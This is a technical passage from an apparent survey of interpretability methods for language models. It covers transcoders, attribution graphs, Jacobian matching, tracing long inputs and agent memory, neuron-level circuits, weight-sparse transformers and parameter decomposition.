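*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons, 0.2% of one MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B, that carry out much of the addition and fall into groups by cycle length. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching features in three open transcoders. Removing these features' contributions reduced accuracy on addition problems from 94.3% to 30.6%. The transcoders also contained features that matched less closely and had weaker effects, which the researchers consider an artefact of training.

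These results suggest that the table and the helix largely describe the same mechanism, though each description is incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that some of their roughly periodic, hard-to-read features are fragments of the geometry. But some important features in their graphs, such as those for numbers that begin with 95, do not fit a description in terms of cycles.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) distinguishes two problems with transcoders. The first is that a transcoder may approximate a curve with many separate features, which makes the mechanism harder to understand, though an analyst can still learn true things from it. The second is that a transcoder may compute the result by a different method than the model uses, which is misleading. For addition, the evidence points mainly to the first problem.

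### The greater-than task in GPT-2

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a less tidy result from applying a CLT to GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues had shown in 2023 how this model handles prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. Certain MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Dunefsky and colleagues had also examined this circuit with transcoders.

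Goodfire's CLT had about 590,000 features, with 79 active per token, and a token accuracy of 59%. The team built a graph for the prompt with the starting year 1711 and selected the features with the strongest direct influence on the ten most likely outputs. They then varied that year across about 100 prompts and calculated which years each feature promoted.

The most influential features did promote later years, and they tended to be active in ordinary text just before large numbers. The CLT therefore found relevant parts without the laborious experiments of the original study. But many features did not behave like the known neurons. Three of them look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison. The strongest feature for the output "18" promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the war began in year 90. Another contributed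 only when the war began in years 6 to 14, and a third only when it began in year 11.

Other features had no obvious connection to the task. One promoted multiples of 5, and one promoted even years after odd ones. A feature that favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, ranked 14th of 137 in influence.

Differences in method may explain part of this disagreement. Goodfire selected features from a single prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts, which would filter out accidental contributors. Goodfire also calculated each feature's direct effect separately, although several partly wrong features can add up to the right answer. The team reasonably regards the study as validating that CLTs can find interesting structure, but finding relevant features is a weaker result than recovering the known circuit. The study also did not test the features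 by changing them in GPT-2.

### Changing what training rewards

Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing shortcuts more heavily. If the sparsity penalty summed the lengths of a feature's vectors instead of taking the length of their concatenation, the penalty for writing to $N$ layers would be about $N$ times the penalty for writing to one. They had not tested this. A reader who tried it on Qwen3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers and found the $\tanh$ penalty harder to tune.

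They also suggest limiting how far ahead a feature can write. With a limit of five layers, a CLT for a 36-layer model would need 170 decoder matrices instead of 666, so training it would take much less compute. A feature could still skip steps within its five layers, and a concept that persists across more than five layers would need several features.

Neither change would guarantee faithfulness, because a transcoder for a single layer can also learn the wrong mechanism. Olah demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

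$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these two features for every input. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature for that input, although the original layer treats it the same as any other. The sparsity penalty again favours the false mechanism, because one special feature replaces three general ones.

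The outputs are the same, but they respond differently to small changes in the input. The Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, records how much each output changes with each input. If the special feature alone produces the first three outputs, for instance as $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, then the Jacobians for these three places at the repeated input are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

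In the real layer, increasing the first input affects only the first output. In the transcoder, it affects all three.

Olah therefore adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss, a technique called Jacobian matching. For a layer as wide as those in Qwen3-8B, each full Jacobian would have almost 17 million entries per token. It is much cheaper to multiply both matrices by a random vector $v$ and compare the results:

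$$\mathbb{E}_v\left[\left\| J_{\text{layer}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \right\|^2\right]$$

With suitably scaled random vectors, this average equals the full squared difference. In the toy model, the extra loss removed the special feature, but the general features for the three affected inputs were slightly distorted.

In principle, the same idea would also penalise the shortcut in Lange and colleagues' network. When both pairs differ, the real second layer responds to small changes in the intermediate results, but a CLT without active second-layer features does not, so their derivatives would not match.

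A transcoder trained with Jacobian matching could satisfy the new loss with features that have large weights but are barely active, which would correct its derivatives but not its mechanism. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other things, the layer's Jacobian includes side effects of this sharing that a readable transcoder should leave out.

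Olah describes the work as very preliminary, and it covers only the toy model. Existing transcoders for language models are far from matching the derivatives of the layers they imitate. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of one MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B and its transcoder, where 1 would be a perfect match. Features that closely resemble single neurons accounted for almost all of that similarity, and the remaining features reached only about 0.05 on their own.

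A low reconstruction error does not rule out such discrepancies. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained transcoders on a model whose correct features are known by design. Their reconstruction error was only 1%, but the vectors their features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, equivalent to an angle of about 45 degrees. Sparse autoencoders did worse, at 0.465, which the paper attributes to their training goal. They can rebuild a vector accurately from convenient features that do not match the mechanism. The paper argues that transcoders avoid relying on such features because they have to reproduce what the layer does to its input.

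## Tracing long inputs and multi-step tasks

Most of the prompts in the previous sections fit on one line. Someone investigating a real failure may have to explain thousands of tokens, such as a long document, several pages of written reasoning, or the record of an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, often using tools). An attribution graph explains only one output token, and it grows much faster than the text. Researchers studying such cases have had to give up some of the detail that makes circuit tracing attractive.

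### How the cost grows with length

To build a graph, a program has to find the incoming connections of every node. Ameisen and colleagues do this with one backward pass per node. The pass starts with the vector that activates a feature and carries it backwards through the model. At each earlier layer and position, the program compares the result with what the active features write there. The total computation is proportional to the number of active features, and most of it goes into the backward passes.

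The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token. At that rate, simple arithmetic gives the following estimates:

| | 50 tokens | 5,000 tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature nodes, each needing a backward pass | 11,750 | 1,175,000 | 100-fold |
| Tokens that a pass may have to cover | 50 | 5,000 | 100-fold |
| Total computation | – | – | at least 10,000-fold |
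| Table of all connections, at 4 bytes per entry | 0.55 GB | 5.5 TB | 10,000-fold |

Computation grows at least as fast as the square of the input length, because a longer input needs more passes and each pass is longer. It can grow faster because attention links each position to every earlier one, so the computation for attention in a single pass already grows with the square of the length.

The table of connections has an entry for every pair of features. About three quarters of the entries are always zero, because influence flows only forwards through the layers and the text. Leaving them out shrinks the table from 5.5 terabytes to about 1.4. Storing only the strongest connections saves far more space, but the program must calculate a connection before it can discard it. The estimate also omits error nodes. A 36-layer model would have 180,000 of them for 5,000 tokens. They need no backward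 passes, since nothing leads into them, but they make the table larger.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, measured similar growth for a simpler kind of graph, whose nodes are whole residual stream vectors instead of features. On Qwen3-8B, doubling the input from 754 to 1,508 tokens made the calculation take 4.4 times as long, rising from 3.01 to 13.33 seconds, but only doubled GPU memory use, from 1.1 to 2.2 gigabytes.

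Running several backward passes at once, as transcoder-based tools do, speeds up the calculation, but it helps less as the text gets longer. On Qwen3-0.6B, running eight passes together was nine times as fast as running them one by one on a 252-token text, but only 2.3 times as fast on a 1,508-token text. At the longer length, running 16 together was slower than running eight.

Their measurements stop at 1,508 tokens, although the agent tasks they studied had an average input of 12,374 tokens. If the time kept growing with the square of the length, an average input would take about 67 times as long as the longest one they timed.

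### Building only the most influential part

Ameisen and colleagues describe an adaptive method for longer prompts. It avoids building a full graph only to prune most of it away:

1. The program finds the connections into the output.
2. It estimates the influence of every node it has reached so far, treating nodes it has not yet explored as errors.
3. It runs backward passes for the most influential unexplored nodes.
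4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has explored a set number of nodes.

If that number is fixed, the number of passes no longer depends on the length of the text. Only the passes themselves get longer.

The worked example from the section on building a graph shows how the stopping point affects the result. That graph had a token, two features, an output and three errors, with a replacement score of 0.375. The program starts with the output and finds that feature 2 has an influence of 0.60 and feature 1 an influence of 0.20. It explores feature 2 next, which raises the estimate for feature 1 to 0.50. If it stops here, feature 1 counts as an error, no influence reaches the token, and the replacement score is 0. Exploring feature 1 as well brings the score to 0.375. A low score for a long prompt may therefore be due to stopping the search early rather than to poor transcoders.

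The search can also miss a feature that works through many weak routes. Suppose that 50 features each supply 1% of the output's input and another 1,000 supply 0.05% each. Suppose also that all of these 1,000 get 80% of their own input from the same early feature. The early feature then has an influence of

$$1{,}000 \times 0.0005 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

This is far more than any of the features that feed the output directly. But the program can find it only by exploring at least one of the 1,000 weak features, and may use up its budget on the 50 stronger ones and their inputs. (The numbers are invented.) An instruction at the start of a long document might work this way, by slightly affecting many later tokens.

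A fixed limit also covers a smaller share of the graph as the text grows. In their study of agent memory, Mao and colleagues kept the 4,096 most important feature nodes for each prompt. At 235 features per token, this would be 35% of the feature nodes for 50 tokens and 0.35% for 5,000. Much of what a limit excludes is irrelevant to the output, but an analyst can't tell how much without exploring more of the graph.

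### Thinning attention

In a text of 5,000 tokens, each attention head computes weights for about 12.5 million pairs of positions. Keeping only the 50 largest weights for each position would leave about 250,000 pairs. Tan and colleagues cite Stream, a 2025 method by Rosser and colleagues that uses sparse attention to make mechanistic interpretability possible on long inputs.

Thinning the attention patterns would reduce the routes between positions in an attribution graph, but not the number of active features. A 5,000-token text would still have more than a million feature nodes, so an analyst would need both thinning and an adaptive search. Removing small weights could also change what the model does, because they can add up. If a position gives 4,950 others a weight of 0.0001 each, together they receive almost half of its attention.

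### One circuit for a whole task

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid building a graph for every prompt. Their method, CircuitLasso, learns a single circuit from many examples of the same task. It runs the model on the examples, records the activations of the chosen components, and tries to predict each component from the earlier ones:

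$$\min_A \; \| X - A^{\top} X \|^2 + \lambda \| A \|_1$$

Here $X$ has a row for each component, which can be a neuron, attention head or sparse autoencoder feature, and a column for each example. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of component $i$ in predicting component $j$, and it must be zero unless $i$ comes before $j$ in the model. The second term penalises the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. The nonzero weights form the circuit.

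CircuitLasso needs no backward passes, and once the program has recorded the activations, the length of the texts no longer affects the amount of computation. Yin and colleagues compare it with EAP-ig, a method that estimates the effect of changing a component and needs two forward passes and one backward pass for every example. They derive a text length above which CircuitLasso should need less computation. For a model with 36 layers, two recorded locations per layer and MLP layers four times as wide as the residual stream, their formula gives about 100 tokens if the regression stops within 0.0001 of the best solution. The formula ignores constant factors, so this is only a rough guide.

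Yin and colleagues report that, on a benchmark with known circuits, CircuitLasso was about as accurate as the intervention-based methods and much faster. They used it on models with up to 9 billion parameters.

The savings come with a serious limitation for anyone studying a long input. The data contain one activation per component and example, so the circuit has no token positions and cannot show which part of a document mattered. The weights also describe statistical dependence, so two features that are both active in legal contracts could be connected even if neither affects the other. Yin and colleagues accept this and present the result as a map of the strongest dependencies, not a measurement of causal effects.

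CircuitLasso also needs many comparable examples. It could suit a task that a model performs thousands of times, such as judging whether sentences are grammatical, but a single failed agent run may have no comparable examples.

### Thousands of output tokens

Even if attribution graphs took less computation to produce, each would still explain only one output token. Suppose a model evaluates 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) by writing "5 + 9 = 14", then "14 + 7 = 21", then "7 × 21 = 147". In a graph for "147", everything the model has already written counts as input. The graph may trace "147" back to "21", but explaining why the model wrote "21" takes another graph, with "21" as the output.

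The graphs for different tokens of the same text would overlap. A model's activations at one position do not depend on later tokens, so the connection between two features is the same in every graph that contains both. An analyst with a complete table of connections could explain any output token with little extra computation, but computing the complete table becomes impractical for long texts. An adaptive search follows different nodes for each output token, so it can reuse less of its earlier computation.

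Joining the graphs also multiplies what is missing from each. In the tests on Qwen3-8B-Base described earlier, the best CLT had an average replacement score of 0.617. Suppose an answer depends on one earlier token, which depends on another, and so on through five graphs with this score. The share of influence that an analyst could follow through features from the answer to the original question would be

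$$0.617^5 \approx 0.09$$

Real reasoning is rarely such a simple chain, and some information passes between positions without going through any written word. But the calculation still shows why explaining many steps requires much better graphs than explaining one.

Nobody could read thousands of graphs anyway, given that one can take hours. An analyst has to choose which tokens to explain.

### Choosing the token where an answer goes wrong

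Tan and colleagues looked for the first token that led a model away from a correct answer. Four language models each proposed a token, and people checked the cases where at least two models agreed. The researchers then looked for a contrast token, which had to lead the model back toward a correct answer when it replaced the wrong token.

They explained the difference between the two tokens' logits:

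$$\Delta \ell = \ell(\text{wrong token}) - \ell(\text{contrast token})$$

Subtracting the correct token's logit from the wrong token's removes whatever supported both equally. If a model writes a comma where it should write "and", for example, features that only signal a pause in the sentence may raise both logits and cancel out. The researchers required a difference of more than 1, which means the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the correct one.

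Many failures did not meet these conditions:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Average input (tokens) | Failures collected | Usable failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | agent tasks | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | mathematics | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | programming | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

For GAIA2, this left 51 cases. The percentages show how often a failure depended on one token with a clear alternative. They are not success rates, because Tan and colleagues had not yet tried to explain any of the failures. The strict conditions exclude failures caused by a series of small errors, and failures so complete that replacing one token would not fix them. The researchers leave errors that build up over several steps for future work.

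Researchers could relax the conditions by accepting a contrast token that does not restore the correct answer. This would give them more cases, but each would be weaker evidence because an analyst would no longer know that the chosen token decided the outcome.

### Coarser graphs for realistic failures

To handle these inputs, Tan and colleagues built graphs without features. Their graphs have one node for each layer and token position, and each node has a single number that measures how much the residual stream there supported the wrong token over the contrast token. For a GAIA2 input of average length on the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, this makes about 445,000 nodes before pruning. A graph with 235 features per token would have 2.9 million.

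The researchers first looked at which input tokens mattered, and turned to the graph only if that was not enough. For most of the usable failures in IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, they found a pattern from the input tokens alone. Most commonly, the model had given too little weight to something relevant in the input. In one IFEval case, the user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma after its opening words. The word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma in this model, though it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B.

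This locates the problem but doesn't explain it. "The model gave too little weight to the instruction" nearly restates the failure, and a graph without features cannot show whether the model misinterpreted the word, failed to retain it or let something else override it. The method could still help a developer find which words of a prompt to change, because hiding the most influential tokens, about two on average, was enough to make the model stop preferring the wrong token.

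The graph added useful information in one case. The model had to begin a name with double angle brackets but wrote "First", a word copied from the instructions. The input tokens showed strong support for both options. In the graph, support for the brackets rose sharply at layer 16, from 6.72 to 14.0, and briefly overtook support for "First". Later layers added more support for "First", which ended 5.25 ahead. An analyst would know from this which layers to examine more closely, but not what those layers computed.

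For mathematics, a substantial share of the usable failures remained unexplained even with the graph. In one, Qwen3-0.6B was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.415. It had correctly written "1.4" but then ranked "0" above "1" as the next digit. The error must come from how the model handled the numbers, which a single value per layer and position is too coarse to show.

Tan and colleagues suggest starting with a coarse graph and then examining only its important parts in more detail, but they left the detailed stage for later work. This approach would suit circuit tracing well, because an analyst could use transcoder features for a few hundred relevant positions instead of all 12,374. However, the coarse graph would have to be reliable, because the detailed stage could not recover anything the coarse graph had excluded.

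### A graph for every reasoning step

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) kept the features but did not try to interpret the graphs. They wanted to know whether a graph differs when a model makes a mistake.

The researchers trained per-layer transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and built a graph for each step of its written reasoning. They reduced each pruned graph to statistics such as the number of active features, how strong and influential those features were, which layers they were in and how densely they were connected. They then trained a standard classifier on these statistics to predict whether a step was correct.

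The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Graph statistics | Best of ten simpler methods |
|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions (true or false) | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words) | 70.2% | 62.6% |

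The simpler methods used the model's output probabilities or its internal vectors without a graph. The graphs contained additional information about errors, especially in arithmetic, but they were much less useful for the word problems. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in the word problems, the classifier would also have flagged about 80% of the correct ones, compared with 37% in arithmetic.

Training the classifier on one kind of task hardly helped it on another. After training on arithmetic expressions, it scored only 57.0% on the word problems, below the best simpler method. After training on the word problems, it scored 45.8% on logical expressions, which is worse than guessing. For arithmetic and word problems, training on all three tasks together worked about as well as training on each separately, but for logic it worked less well. A developer would therefore need labelled mistakes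 from every kind of reasoning the classifier should monitor.

The connections in the graphs may also have contributed only a little. In arithmetic, removing the statistics on the graph's shape lowered the score from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing those on features' strength and influence lowered it to 88.3%. This suggests that much of the signal lies in which features are active and how strongly, but the groups of statistics overlap, so these differences may understate what each group contributes.

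Zhao and colleagues also used a graph to correct a mistake. For the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied by 7 too early and got 98. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers traced it to a strongly active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero, the model wrote "14 + 7 = 21" and went on to the correct answer. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

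These two cases show that the features affected the mistakes, but they give little evidence of what caused the mistakes. A last-layer feature associated with multiplication can directly promote the word "Multiply", so the model unsurprisingly stopped writing the word when the feature was turned off. To explain the mistake, an analyst would have to find out why the feature became active too early.

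The study also leaves out the most difficult part of long reasoning. When the researchers labelled the steps, most disagreements concerned those that followed a mistake, where a calculation can be correct in itself but rest on a wrong number. They therefore discarded everything after the first wrong step. They also chose a model that does not search and backtrack as dedicated reasoning models do, because such detours can obscure the individual steps. Tan and colleagues similarly turned off the models' extended reasoning for three of their four benchmarks. Both studies therefore provide little evidence about how a model notices and corrects a mistake.

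Zhao and colleagues judge each step separately and do not join the graphs. They say the method takes too much computation to be a practical checker, and present it as a scientific instrument.

### Following influence through the written text

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) joins the steps, but without looking inside the model. The nodes of its graphs are the sentences or tokens of the prompt and the model's own text. A connection measures how much an earlier sentence influenced a later one, for example by how much less likely the later sentence becomes when the researchers remove the earlier one.

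The CAGE method sets negative influences to zero and scales the rest to sum to 1 for each generated sentence. It then adds up the influence over all paths with the formula used for attribution graphs of features.

A small invented example shows what the indirect paths add. A question has two sentences, and the model writes one intermediate step before its answer:

| Influence on | From question sentence 1 | From question sentence 2 | From the intermediate step |
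|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate step | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| Answer, direct | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Answer, total | 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.68 | 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.32 | 0.70 |

The answer depends mostly on the first sentence, because the model had already used it in the intermediate step. Many earlier methods count only the prompt's direct influence, and by that measure the first sentence hardly seems to matter.

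Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with this direct approach, using four models with up to 8 billion parameters and five ways of measuring influence. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into school mathematics questions. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the influence was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE covered more of the relevant sentences than the direct approach in 17 of 20 comparisons. When they measured influence in Qwen3-4B by removing sentences, CAGE covered 44% of the relevant sentences and the direct approach covered 19%.

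This measure assumes that all relevant sentences matter about equally, so it would penalise an accurate method if one mattered much more than the others. The inserted sentences are also easy to recognise because they just read "Unrelated sentence." The researchers obtained better evidence by removing prompt sentences in order of their supposed importance and measuring how quickly the original output became less likely. The sentences that CAGE ranked highest had a greater effect, by 11% to 16% on average, in all 80 comparisons reported for two mathematics and question-answering sets and a fact-listing task.

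The simplifications matter more for real reasoning. If a model writes "Wait, that's wrong", that sentence makes its earlier answer less likely, but CAGE discards such negative influences. Walker and Ewetz explain that keeping them makes the totals unstable, because positive and negative effects alternate along a path and can cancel out. CAGE also traces all shares back to the prompt, so when a step depends on a fact the model learned in training, such as the boiling point of water, it still attributes the whole step to earlier text.

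The method can therefore show which sentences an answer depended on, but not how the model used them. In the arithmetic example, it could link "98" to "14" and to the 7 in the question, but it has no node to represent a multiplication feature that became active too early.

### Tracing an agent's memory

Agents are even harder to trace because their work is divided among separate calls to the model. Nothing inside the model carries over from one call to the next unless the software passes it on as text. Mao and colleagues studied this in mem0, an open-source memory system for agents. It uses a model to extract facts from a conversation (Write), decide whether to add, update, delete or keep stored facts (Manage), and answer a question from retrieved facts (Read).

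Errors in the earlier operations can go unnoticed. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B replaced a stored fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. The update instruction was valid output, and the error would appear only when someone later asked about the car.

The researchers built separate graphs for each operation, using short prompts like those described in the section on training. They made 200 graphs per operation and model, all from cases the model had handled correctly, and looked for features that recurred. To test these features, they switched off the ten most important ones on new prompts and compared the effect with switching off random features from the same layers.

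In Qwen3-0.6B, this worked only for Manage, where the correct features lowered the probability of the model's choice by about 26 percentage points more than the random ones did. In models with at least 4 billion parameters, it worked for all three operations. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can decide what to do with a memory even when they cannot reliably extract or use its content. The result may depend partly on the task format, since Manage has only four possible answers. In a second memory system, where Write produces more structured output, the Write features had a clear effect even in the smallest model.

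Mao and colleagues then used the features to find out which operation had caused each of 193 wrong answers from Qwen3-8B. For each answer, they repeated the final Read call, switching off the features typical of Write, Manage and Read in turn. They blamed the operation whose features, when switched off, reduced the probability of the answer most. This method identified the responsible operation in 76.2% of cases.

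That is a good result for a method that needs no labelled failures, but a language model that simply read the record of the whole process was right about 73.1% of the 193 failures, only six fewer than the method. The correct labels came partly from another language model, which agreed with people 79% to 84% of the time, so errors in the labels could easily outweigh that difference. The paper also gives an accuracy of 51.0% for always naming the most common operation, but by its own counts that operation, Read, accounts for 79 of the 193 failures, which would give 40.9%.

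The method also examines only the final call. It relies on a statistical link between the features that matter there and the operation that failed earlier, and does not trace the error back from call to call. To explain the lost fact about the car, an analyst would need to find the Manage call that deleted it and build a graph for that call. The stored text would connect that graph to the final call's graph, just as a written number connects two steps of a calculation.

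Changing the features in the complete system had erratic effects. The researchers measured how many facts the system recalled when they altered the Write and Read features:

| Model | Unchanged | Features switched off | Features at 5 times their strength | Features at 10 times their strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83.8% | 79.4% | 21.8% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.0% | 24.0% | 93.2% | 91.8% |
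| Qwen3-14B | 92.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% | 96.4% |

When the features were switched off in the 8-billion-parameter model, most facts were lost, roughly as the graphs would suggest. In the largest model, switching them off increased recall. Mao and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the same work over more features. In any case, a feature's effect on the next word of a short prompt poorly predicted its effect on the whole system.

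The researchers acknowledge that real agents also work with longer conversations, which may involve mechanisms that do not appear in these short prompts. Their graphs cannot explain how Read chooses among several stored facts, because that choice depends largely on attention.

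## Methods that avoid a separately trained replacement

If a transcoder is too inaccurate for a prompt, or nobody has trained one for the model, an analyst can trace through the model's own neurons, switch to a model trained to be readable, or split up the model's weights instead of imitating its layers. For long inputs, it may be enough to read what the model represents without tracing how it computed those representations.

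### Tracing through the model's own neurons

A graph made of neurons has no reconstruction error and requires no training. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues used neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold as a baseline and found that these neurons did worse than transcoders.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier comparison of neurons with transcoders did not test neurons with the gradient-based tracing used for the transcoders. A strongly active neuron can be irrelevant to the output, so a threshold on activation may keep the wrong neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues instead rank neurons by their influence on the output.

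Their circuits are small partly because they are built from the activations of individual MLP neurons. An MLP layer computes these activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of that vector as neurons, though each entry mixes thousands of neurons. Using the activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller.

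They also use a more efficient way to measure influence, called RelP. Like a transcoder graph, it holds attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed. The neurons need one more adjustment, because in models such as Llama a neuron's activation is a product of two values, $g$ and $u$, that both depend on the layer's input:

$$h = s \, g \, u$$

RelP also holds $s$, a factor that comes from the activation function, constant. Suppose that $s = 1$, $g = 3$ and $u = 4$, so the activation $s \times g \times u$ is 12. Multiplying each value by its derivative gives $3 \times 4 = 12$ for $g$ and $4 \times 3 = 12$ for $u$, a total of 24. RelP halves both so that the credit adds up to the activation. It scores every neuron in one backward pass, while the older method took ten in these experiments.

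The main test used the subject-verb agreement task that Marks and colleagues had used for autoencoder circuits. Arora and colleagues kept the highest-ranked neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and set all others to their average activation. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. Autoencoder circuits had to be about as large to perform as well.

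This is good evidence that neurons should be included in any comparison, but it doesn't show that they are better than transcoders, which the study did not test. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested both and got lower replacement scores with neurons than with Google's transcoders. The figure of 200 also does not include connections. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the behaviour.

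For the Dallas question, they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed much the same groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's answer in the way the group's label suggested. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of the capital.

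The other 234 neurons show why this approach is laborious. Even the selected neurons fit their groups only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". Neurons can also take negative values, and a neuron's positive and negative values may have different meanings. One neuron in an agreement circuit is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

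Tracing circuits through neurons removes the trained proxy and the error nodes, but it leaves attention unexplained and makes the graph harder to read. Automatic grouping, as in ADAG, reduces the work of reading it. For a model without transcoders, tracing neurons is probably the starting point that needs the fewest resources.

### Training a model with few connections

Neurons would be easier to interpret if each had only a few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models with this property by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many entries.

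The researchers trained the models to predict Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

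The complete circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either type. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. Unlike a standard attribution graph, this circuit shows why the head attends where it does.

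Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head treats a high enough average as a sign of a nested list. This method should fail on long lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. In an invented example where each opening bracket contributes 1, two of them in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, less than a single bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did make this mistake on long lists, which is stronger evidence for the mechanism than reproducing the behaviour used to find it. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

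Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, for both training and use. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the best ones, and have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Interpreting the circuits is also still limited by human effort. Each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took about a day, even though they had chosen tasks that looked simple.

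*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The paper also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable. In a model with 999 zeros for every nonzero weight, the zeros alone would bring the overall percentage to 99.9%, so the result for the nonzero weights is more informative.

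When someone investigates an existing model, the readable circuit still belongs to a different model. To link the two, Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. They trained the sparse model so that a computation could start in one model, pass through a bridge and finish in the other with little effect on the predictions.

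Gao and colleagues tried this on an ordinary model with four layers. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, then translated that change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. These are two hand-picked examples in a very small model, and a bridged model is still a trained proxy that could reach the same result in a different way. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. That would take less computation, but it wouldn't reduce the risk that the proxy works differently from the original.

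### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition keeps the original model and divides its weights into simple pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

The vector $v_c$ determines which input direction a piece responds to, and $u_c$ determines the direction of its output. Finding the pieces takes training, but the pieces and the remainder, $\Delta$, add up exactly to the original weights. A transcoder, by contrast, is a different function with similar outputs.

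An additional network estimates how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favours pieces that are rarely important. It also requires that removing any combination of the unimportant pieces, wholly or partly, hardly changes the output.

The phrase "in any combination" matters because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece raises a token's logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that removes all supposedly unimportant pieces together could dismiss them. Removing either one alone shifts the logit by 5, which shows that both matter. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers test random ones and also search for the ones that do the most damage.

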